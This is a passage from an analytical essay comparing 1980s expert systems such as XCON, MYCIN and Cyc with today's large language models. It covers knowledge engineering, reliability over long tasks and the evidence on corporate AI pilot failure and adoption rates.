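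Cheng borrows the phrase "Polanyi's Revenge" from the title of a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati in Communications of the ACM. In Cheng's summary, expert systems were a large-scale engineering test that confirmed Polanyi's point. But Kambhampati was also giving a warning, because he thought AI researchers had become so attached to learning from data that they were neglecting knowledge people could simply state. He wanted systems that could take advice as well as learn. For example, a company that knows its own refund policy has no reason to make a model infer it from old emails.

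### Updating, inspecting and correcting

Suppose DEC had launched a new disk cabinet and wanted XCON, its configuration program, to use it. An engineer would add the cabinet to the parts database, find and change the rules that dealt with cabinets, and rerun old orders. This could take days. The change would then apply to every order, and if a configuration looked wrong, the engineer could trace which rules had produced it.

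A developer can make the same change to an LLM in two ways. One is to train the model further on documents about the cabinet. This alters many weights at once, and nobody can identify the ones that now hold the cabinet's dimensions or be certain that nothing else has changed. The other is to put the new manual into the prompt without changing the weights. This takes minutes and needs no programming, and the model can use the manual alongside what it learned in training, but it may not apply the manual the same way on every order.

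The trade-off is clearer when someone has to correct a mistake. An XCON engineer who found the faulty rule could be fairly sure it was the cause. If an LLM puts a drive in the wrong cabinet, there is no rule to look up. The model can generate an explanation on request, but it may not describe the calculation behind the answer. The usual remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt and try again on a set of old orders, much as knowledge engineers made changes to MYCIN and reran test cases.

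Hand-written rules therefore keep an advantage where a task is narrow and stable and mistakes have serious consequences. They lose it as the number of situations grows, because being able to inspect every rule is less useful when there are 10,000 of them and half will change within a year.

### The return of hand-made knowledge

People are again writing down what specialists know, in other forms and on a larger scale. This is the strongest objection to the claim that LLMs escaped the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

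Companies that use the models also write some of this knowledge by hand. They write long prompts describing how to handle particular cases. They build retrieval libraries, which are collections of documents with software that searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. When a new price list comes out, somebody has to remove the old one from the library, or the model may quote it. Programmers also use instruction files to explain to an agent how their project works. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) examined 2,303 such files from 1,925 software projects and found that developers kept extending them through frequent small additions and that many had become difficult to read. McDermott had described a similar problem with adding rules to XCON one at a time.

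Companies that develop the models pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write exercises, example answers and grading rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and software uses it to score the model's attempts. In training, the scores determine how the model's weights change. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, gives an idea of the labour involved. Its 262 physicians produced 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly five times as many criteria as XCON had rules.

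TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for this work, was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, a rate of about $550 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is nearly a fifth of all AI investment in 1985, but only about 0.2 percent of what companies invested in AI in 2024. The full share is higher because Mercor has competitors and the developers also employ specialists directly. But even at ten times Mercor's figure, specialists' knowledge would be a small part of the industry's spending, whereas it was the main expense of building an expert system.

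In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, drew a pessimistic conclusion from this kind of work. Developers were paying for exercises that taught models to use particular programs, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel pointed out that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argued, most of this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AI with the full range of human abilities is not close. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who had compared the work to the expert systems era, except that specialists now supplied many examples of their reasoning instead of turning it into code.

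Patel leaves out a third possibility. A developer might expect models to learn on the job eventually and still prefer to teach a common skill once, before release, rather than have every customer's copy learn it separately. Companies train new staff in the basics for the same reason. So spending on spreadsheet exercises is weak evidence about what developers expect.

Patel's point is stronger for tasks that few workplaces share. He described a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem. Patel answered that employees are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job, adjusted to how one laboratory prepares its slides. Knowledge engineers in the 1980s had the same difficulty because much of a specialist's work consists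 of small local tasks that are not worth a project of their own.

### Whether the work carries over to other tasks

The two eras differ most clearly in how much use people can get out of knowledge once somebody has written it down. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about tax. Using that knowledge to give tax advice would normally mean recoding it, because the programmers built in assumptions about how the program would use it. Expert systems were supposed to be more flexible, and the MYCIN group did reuse its inference engine, but mostly not the rules. XCON's knowledge of cabinets did not help anyone configure telephone exchanges, so AT&T had to begin with its own products.

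DEC did reuse some knowledge within the same family of products. In October 1980 two members of the support group extended XCON from one model of VAX computer to a second, and much of the knowledge was common to both. Although the task was the same in principle for the older PDP-11 range, it was harder because the range had over ten times as many parts and looser constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thought that XCON would probably have failed at DEC if he had started with the PDP-11.

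Training examples can improve a model at tasks they barely cover. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank a model's attempts, almost entirely in English. The trained model became better at following instructions in other languages and at answering questions about computer code, although the contractors had supplied few examples of either. The evidence was informal, and the model sometimes replied in English to a question in another language. Hand-written rules could not generalize in this way, so adding a rule about disk drives to XCON would not have improved its handling of tape drives.

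This also changes maintenance. XCON applied its rules to every order, so a new rule could clash with an old one, and the chance of a clash grew with the rule base. A grading rubric is used during training, not when a customer uses the model. Two rubrics for different medical conversations can conflict without anyone having to reconcile them, because training produces some compromise between them. But nobody chooses that compromise or can easily check it.

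It is unclear how far training on specialists' material carries over to other subjects, though Patel's examples suggest that it does so less than developers would like. If a model needed separate exercises for each kind of software, each branch of medicine and each country's tax law, the cost would rise with the number of subjects, as it did for expert systems. But the developer would still sell the result to millions of customers, whereas DEC had to recover the cost of XCON's rules from its own orders.

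Customers' own prompts, libraries and instruction files are much closer to the hand-written knowledge in expert systems. One company's notes on its refund policy are useless to another, and they go out of date as the business changes, however capable the model is. The model's developer can also replace it with a version that responds differently to the same instructions, so the customer has to retest them.

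Generative AI helps customers mainly by reducing the specialized skills they need to maintain a system. DEC's maintainers needed three months to learn a programming language before they could change the rules. An office manager can correct a retrieval library by replacing a document, and most of the documents already exist because employees need them too. By Haigh's account of the collapse, this matters more than how the model acquired its general knowledge. The advantage is smaller for elaborate systems, where companies still need engineers to design the tests and work out why an answer was wrong.

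### Language models as rule writers

LLMs can also do part of the knowledge engineer's job. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to write knowledge bases in Prolog, a programming language that reasons from facts and rules. Their software starts with a topic, such as the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. It prompts the model for a limited number of related concepts and the relations between them, then repeats the request for each new concept until it reaches a set depth. It converts the replies into Prolog, removes duplicates and checks the syntax. A specialist can then read and correct the result.

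The researchers checked 250 facts and found two errors, an accuracy of 99.2 percent. Allowing for the sample size, they put the true accuracy at no less than 90.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. If this accuracy held up elsewhere, a company could produce the first draft of a rule base in an afternoon, and people could inspect each line.

However, the test covered only the easier part of the problem. Facts such as who wrote a book or which movement a philosopher belonged to appear on thousands of web pages, and each fact does not depend on the others. The XCON rule about disk drives had 14 conditions that all had to be correct, and it depended on what other rules had already done. Even at an error rate of 0.8 percent, a rule base the size of XCON's would contain about 80 wrong rules, and a specialist would have to read all 10,129 to find them.

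With this method, specialists check knowledge instead of supplying it. That should save time, since DEC's specialists were much better at spotting XCON's mistakes than at listing what they knew. They needed eight hours to check their first order, two for the second and about one for each of the other 48. A model could have drafted many of the general rules from DEC's manuals, but the specialists would still have had to check the resulting configurations, and someone at the factory would still have had to explain what happened to incomplete orders.

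## Narrow programs and general ones

One LLM can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test. Defenders of the present boom often cite this breadth, but customers will pay for it only if the work is good enough to use.

A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do without anyone rebuilding it, and its reliability is the share of attempts at a given task that it gets right. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable but hardly general, while a bright student on the first day of a job is fairly general but not very reliable.

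### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, was reliable but narrow. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described its limits in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). On the blood infections and meningitis it was built for, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But when a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the treatment ended. This was a demonstration, as MYCIN never went into production use.

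The program's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics. They could not represent illness or death, so no rule could compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left to live.

McCarthy called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually didn't indicate when they had reached its limits. The second fault is more dangerous. When a user entered a bacterium that wasn't on MYCIN's list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program printed "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. Cholera was on the list, so MYCIN recommended a treatment without warning that the most urgent part was missing.

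Specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. Some told McCarthy that doctors could use MYCIN if somebody kept it up to date, while others said it was nowhere near usable. McCarthy thought a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, and he suspected programmers of assuming that their users were idiots. If he was right, brittleness does little harm when the user is an expert. But vendors were selling expert systems as a replacement for scarce experts, and a customer without an expert would have had nobody to notice the mistake.

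### Cyc and breadth by hand

Doug Lenat thought giving a program far more knowledge would cure its brittleness. In 1984 he left Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. There he started Cyc, a knowledge base meant to hold the things everybody knows.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that when people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, including analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy army. If Cyc contained a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, the program could suggest that its editors create one. They also expected a large knowledge base to be easier to extend, because an editor could usually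 find a similar entry, copy it and change the details.

Their own example of an entry suggests how slow the work was. An encyclopedia article stated that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The team found six things this could mean, each of which needed its own formal definition. For instance, the wings might be short in absolute terms, short for a water bird, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. The intended meaning was that grebes have a smaller ratio of wing to body than other water birds.

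By 1995, the Cyc team had entered about a million statements by hand, including that you have to be awake to eat (Lenat, *CYC*, 1995). Many were true only in some circumstances. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but this doesn't hold during heart surgery or in total darkness. The team therefore had to sort the statements into hundreds of contexts, each with its own assumptions.

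Published figures for the size of the Cyc project differ widely. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983. But Lenat put the work since 1984 at one person-century, which 400 people would have completed in three months. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives 600 person-years and $60 million for the first 18 years, including eight after Cyc had left MCC. According to a National Academies report from the early 1990s, MCC's whole budget was about $55 million a year, which also covered research on subjects such as superconductivity and computer-aided design. Ten years at that rate comes to $550 million, so Haigh's figures probably describe the entire consortium.

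The smaller figures don't quite agree either. Going from 100 person-years in 1995 to 600 in 2002 would have taken about 70 people working full-time, but Lenat's company, Cycorp, had only 54 employees in 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). Lenat's figure of 100 person-years may have left out some kinds of work. Still, Cyc was a project of dozens of people, not hundreds.

Cyc eventually got the labour Lenat had asked for. According to Haigh, Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary on a researchers' mailing list, puts the total at more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. Liu's *Cyc* gives the cost as $200 million over 40 years and finds no evidence that the program ever became generally intelligent. In Lenat's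 defence, much of that labour went into contracts that kept the company in business. He told MIT Technology Review that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

Few outsiders ever tested Cyc. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned it briefly in 1994. Stanford Magazine quotes his complaint that Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. DEC had likewise found, with its incomplete orders, that the most obvious facts are the easiest to overlook.

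Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider dealing in which the program used common sense to work out from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and so must have known each other. But even after three decades of adding general knowledge to Cyc, staff still had to interview specialists and read company documents for each new customer, as knowledge engineers had done in the 1980s.

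Lenat had considered letting a program learn from text but rejected the idea. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about words could not settle such cases, and that a program needed a large store of knowledge before it could learn by reading. He was right that programs needed broad knowledge, but LLMs start with none, learn from such statistics, and now settle these cases routinely.

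### What current models can do

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's general models, on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer on 49, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would have taken a world expert up to a day. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions.

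One example from software is the factoring of RSA challenge numbers, each of which is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes tests how secure a common kind of encryption is. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had reached 896 bits with the help of Claude, the company's general model, which it did not build for factoring numbers. Another engineer had reached 862 bits 16 days earlier with a different AI agent. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics chips.

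OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 math problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

That is a success rate of about 9 percent, which would be far too low for a program that configured computers. It is impressive in mathematics, because failures do little harm and other people or programs can check the successes. How reliable a general system needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily somebody can spot it.

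LLMs' abilities are also uneven across tasks. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), had models choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, random variation could easily move a score by five points, so even 60 percent was barely distinguishable from guessing. A person who could do the physics calculations would probably judge research proposals better than chance. A customer can't safely infer one LLM ability from another and has to test each use separately.

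### Altered puzzles

Haigh tested a different weakness with six altered Monty Hall puzzles, which he described in Communications of the ACM. In the usual puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. Switching to the third door raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In one of Haigh's versions, the host reveals the car, and ChatGPT still recommended switching to the other closed door. In another, there are only two doors, and ChatGPT recommended switching even though the host had opened the second door to show a goat, which meant the contestant had already picked the car.

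*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) had already described this kind of error in neural networks. A network can learn a pattern that gives right answers on its training data for the wrong reasons, and then fail on a case that only looks the same. Mitchell saw this as a new form of the brittleness of expert systems. Haigh got a confident answer with no warning, as did the user who asked MYCIN about cholera.

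His test dates from 2024, and he did not state which version of ChatGPT he used. Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the same weakness in *MATH-Perturb*. They slightly changed each of 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. It still solved most of them, a much milder failure than getting all six wrong.

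Haigh also cited research finding that LLMs' reasoning collapses on problems unlike those in their training data. That is no longer true in general. The physics calculations were unpublished, and a model can't copy the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody had solved. But these results don't quite answer his puzzles, which slightly alter famous ones, because an entirely new problem has no famous original to mislead the model. This risk is greatest in routine work, where most cases follow a familiar pattern and an exception may differ by a word or two, such as a standard contract clause with one "not" added.

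### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose that one wrong step ruins the result and that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. The chance of finishing correctly is then the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. With a 99 percent success rate per step, the chance of finishing a 20-step task correctly is 82 percent (0.99^20).

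| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |

A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will fail an unsupervised 20-step task almost two times in three. XCON had faults in roughly 16 percent of its orders, at about 1,000 steps per order, which works out to a success rate of 99.98 percent per step. Its builders could reach that rate because the program did only one thing.

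The calculation is too pessimistic for any system that can notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, a check catches nine in ten of its errors, and the agent gets one more try whenever the check catches one. Its chance of getting each step right rises to 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 99.3 percent, and it completes 20 steps 86 percent of the time instead of 36 percent. If the check catches only half of the errors, the agent completes 20 steps 59 percent of the time.

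Much of what agents have achieved in mathematics and software has depended on good ways to check their work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. Even a tiny error rate would have ruined such a long chain of reasoning without proof-checking software, which rejects any step that doesn't follow. Software tests are a weaker check because they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Business plans and legal strategies have no comparable check, so a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

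A second try also helps less if the agent repeats its mistake. An agent that misreads the customer's request at the start can carry out all 20 steps perfectly, pass every check and deliver the wrong thing.

The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put this at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the length for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes.

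Customers usually need a model to succeed more than half the time. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. If the risk of failure had been the same in every minute of work, that limit would have been about 93 minutes. The model therefore failed some fairly short tasks even though it completed much longer ones, so its longest successes were a poor guide to how far a customer could trust it.

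Agents have improved a great deal since then, and as of December 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But good checks are easiest to write for well-specified tasks, so progress on those tasks may overstate progress on vaguer work.

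### Tasks and jobs

Senator argues, using the example of medical diagnosis, that even a system that does a task perfectly may save little labour. He gives no figures, but if diagnosis takes 10 percent of a doctor's time and a program eliminates that time, the doctor can see at most 11 percent more patients.

A narrow program could be valuable even if it saved no time. It could save lives by catching diseases that doctors missed, and MYCIN's test scores suggest that it might have helped a practising physician in this way. Narrow programs could also save a lot of labour where the job itself was narrow, as XCON did with the work of DEC's technical editors. Senator's point therefore applies best to professions with many different duties.

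Radiology has provided a more recent test, since software that reads medical scans has been on sale for years. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talked to patients and colleagues, supervised scans and taught. If reading an image took no time, a radiologist could do at most 56 percent more work. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, so they evidently did not expect to need fewer radiologists.

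Most of that software was narrow. One program might look for strokes and another for lung nodules. An LLM could also summarise the patient's history, draft the report and answer a colleague's routine question. Doing many tasks matters because the more of a job a system automates, the more each further tenth raises output. Automating the first tenth raises output by 11 percent. Going from eight-tenths to nine-tenths doubles it, because the worker's share falls from a fifth of the job to a tenth. Expert systems rarely got beyond the first few tenths in a varied profession. General systems could go much further, and if they do, Senator's argument becomes much weaker.

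How far LLMs get depends partly on their reliability, because somebody has to check their work. Suppose an LLM does 80 percent of a job, and checking that part takes a quarter as long as doing it by hand. The worker then needs 40 percent of the original time and can produce two and a half times as much. If checking takes three-quarters as long, the worker can produce only 25 percent more, and much of the benefit of breadth is lost. Checking tends to be quick when a number must match or a program must run, and slow when a reader has to go back to every source.

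Some parts of a job also resist automation because they depend on other people. Senator gives the example of an airline booking that several employees handle over several days. Each needs the current record, so the database matters more than any clever program, and an AI system is of little use unless it can read and update it. An agent with access to the company's software can do this, which a stand-alone expert system could not. But the agent can also act on a misunderstanding and cancel a passenger's seat, whereas an expert system would only have printed bad advice.

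## Corporate pilots then and now

Companies usually learn during a pilot how much checking an AI system needs and how well it fits with the rest of their work. People who expect the LLM boom to end badly often cite the high failure rate of generative AI pilots. There is a precedent from the 1980s, when many companies built expert systems that impressed managers but never became part of anyone's daily work.

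### Inside a 1980s AI group

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 large corporations were rushing to set up AI groups, and that anyone claiming a few months of AI experience could find well-paid work. According to Senator, IBM, DEC, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors all developed expert systems for internal use. A new group typically bought a shell, found a specialist willing to be interviewed, and built a prototype.

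Expert system prototypes tended to impress because developers handled the easy cases first, as they had with XCON. A manager who saw XCON at that stage would have thought it was nearly finished, though most of its rules were still unwritten. DEC could afford to keep developing it, but a company with a less valuable problem to solve had little reason to wait as long.

Many groups also chose their problems badly. Senator thinks that at the height of the boom they started with the technology and then looked for a use. In articles from 1985 and 1986, he finds an assumption that qualified AI scientists were so scarce that they could pick their projects from many willing sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably put off later sponsors. Finished prototypes were also usually not connected to the company's databases.

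The chemical company DuPont avoided some of these problems. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) describes how DuPont taught its own staff to build small expert systems on personal computers instead of relying on a central team of knowledge engineers. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* states that by 1988 DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 a year per system in use, roughly the cost of one engineer, so the approach made sense only if the people who used a system could also maintain it. Many of the 500 systems in development were probably new, so the five-to-one ratio of systems in development to systems in use is not a failure rate.

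Expert systems that reached daily use did not always stay in use. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?*, followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had declined for reasons other than technical or economic failure: users had never accepted them, the developers had left, nobody had organised the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities had changed. Senator likewise notes that AI projects, like other software projects, failed for non-technical reasons.

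### The 95 percent figure

Senator also repeats the most quoted figure about today's pilots, that 95 percent of them fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group with roots in the MIT Media Lab that develops software to connect AI agents. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a Fortune article of August 18, brought the number to a wide audience.

Between January and June 2025, the NANDA researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a custom tool as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss, but did not define "marked" or "sustained". Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the effect also had to appear within six months. By that standard, a tool that broke even or was on course to pay for itself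 the following year counted as a failure.

The 95 percent figure also overstates how often pilots failed, because it includes organisations that never ran one. In Wiblin's reading, 60 percent of the organisations had investigated AI tools made for a specific task, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into successful use. On those figures, 80 percent never ran a pilot, and about a quarter of those that did succeeded.

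*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) points out that the report's chart doesn't show how these percentages relate to one another. The 5 percent could be a share of pilots, which would make the headline correct. But if the percentages come from the 52 interviews, about ten organisations ran a pilot, and 5 percent of ten is half an organisation. Wiblin's reading gives two or three successes out of ten, which is at least possible. If the researchers also counted the 153 survey responses, there would have been about 41 pilots, and two successes among them would fit the headline. Nobody can rule this out without the data.

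Even if the number's meaning were clear, the sample would be too small for a precise estimate. With two or three successes among ten pilots, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 10 percent to more than half.

Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the report several times and could not find where the 95 percent came from. Werbach also noted that a tool could miss the report's standard for success and still bring some return, although the report puts the share of organisations with no return at 95 percent. The same chart shows a much better result for general-purpose LLMs, which 80 percent of all the organisations had investigated and 40 percent had successfully implemented.

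Wiblin also questions the authors' motives. All four were working on AI agents or software for them, and the report recommends agent software, including NANDA, as a remedy for the failures it describes. It also recommends buying from outside suppliers. A conflict of interest is a reason to want the data, even though it doesn't make the interviews false. The data matter all the more because the Fortune article gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees.

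Some of the critics' own evidence is weak too. Raynovich's firm keeps a database of more than 130 corporate AI projects, all with reported gains, but he admits the firm built it by looking for successes. Wiblin says the successful quarter turned a profit, but a productivity gain would also have counted as success. The critics' main criticism still holds. The report is fair evidence that few organisations could point to a large, measurable gain from a custom AI tool in early 2025, but it can't establish how often pilots fail or show what happened to those still unfinished in June.

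Two months later, a Wharton report found that 75 percent of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts this finding with NANDA's 95 percent figure. The two can both be true, because a small positive return would meet Wharton's standard but not NANDA's. Both also depend on what people in companies believed about their own projects, and such beliefs can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging how much time they save.

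### Adoption and productivity

Official surveys avoid some of these problems by using representative samples and a simpler question. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A further rise seemed likely, since 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months.

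Comparisons with earlier years need care because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used a chatbot only for its accounts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Growth was fast even before the change. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) puts the increase at 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

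The share of firms using AI looks low beside other estimates partly because most firms are small, and smaller firms are less likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The GenAI Divide* mostly concerned larger organisations, and Senator cites a figure of 78 percent for organisations using AI in at least one function.

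Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a July 2026 working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21 percent were. This seems inconsistent with large numbers of firms giving up on AI. But the survey counts a firm where one employee uses AI once a fortnight the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around it. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI also did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

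It is less certain whether using generative AI makes companies more productive. The best-known positive result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers at a single firm as it introduced an LLM-based assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. Because the firm introduced the assistant in stages, the study could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet, which makes this stronger evidence than a manager's opinion.

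Gains on that scale don't appear in broader data. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, with no noticeable effect on pay or hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 80 percent of the firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

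These results are more consistent than they seem. If 40 percent of a company's workers used AI and each saved 3 percent of their time, the company would save 1.2 percent of its working hours. Few executives would notice that, especially if staff spent the saved time on other work. A customer support centre is different because nearly everyone does the same task, so one tool can speed up most of the work.

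In October 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reported that only 3 percent of organisations had reached their goals for productivity and savings from AI, according to the technology advisory firm Gartner. The result depends on how ambitious the goals were. A company that aimed to cut its costs by 30 percent but cut them by 10 would have missed its target, though few owners would want it to switch the system off. In another survey, Gartner found that 22 percent of organisations had spread AI successfully across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Roughly 11 percent of respondents did not know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025, so they could not work out a return.

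### Abandoned projects and cancelled agents

Companies' use of AI seems to be rising even as many of their AI projects fail. S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production had risen from 17 to 42 percent. The average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its proofs of concept, which are small trials to test whether an idea can work. S&P Global links the increase to how quickly companies had adopted generative AI.

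The consultancy ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31 percent of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share of the year before, though only one in four was bringing the growth the company had expected. Abandonments and successes can both increase when companies are starting far more projects and finishing old ones.

*Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, November 2026) reported that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Alone, this figure is weak evidence of how well the technology works, since it would include a firm that dropped one of 20 projects but not a firm that never tried any. Unclear goals do recall Senator's complaint about groups that chose the technology before the problem.

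Gartner (2025) forecast in June that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that most of the projects were early experiments driven by hype, and that models were not yet capable enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did so, and that the rest had renamed chatbots and older automation software.

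Gartner did not explain how it arrived at 40 percent. It published a poll of 3,412 people who had attended its webinars, but the poll covered how much their organisations had invested, not cancellations. Of those polled, 19 percent reported a significant investment. The forecast has a year left to run, and Gartner has not withdrawn it. One of its analysts presented it again in Tokyo in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press. Even in 2028, the forecast will be hard to check unless somebody counts the projects.

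One of Gartner's reasons for the forecast has weakened since 2025, because agents have become much more capable. The other reasons have more to do with management and could still lead to many cancellations. But the use of agents could grow even if the forecast comes true. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17 percent of organisations have deployed agents and more than 60 percent expect to within two years. If only half of the additional organisations followed through, the share with agents would still more than double.

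### How often ordinary software projects fail

These rates mean little unless we know how often companies abandon other software. The most quoted figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm whose *CHAOS Report* for 1994 found that companies cancelled 31 percent of their software projects. Another 53 percent were late, over budget or short of promised features, and only 16 percent succeeded. By 2020, Standish's figure for failed projects had fallen to 19 percent.

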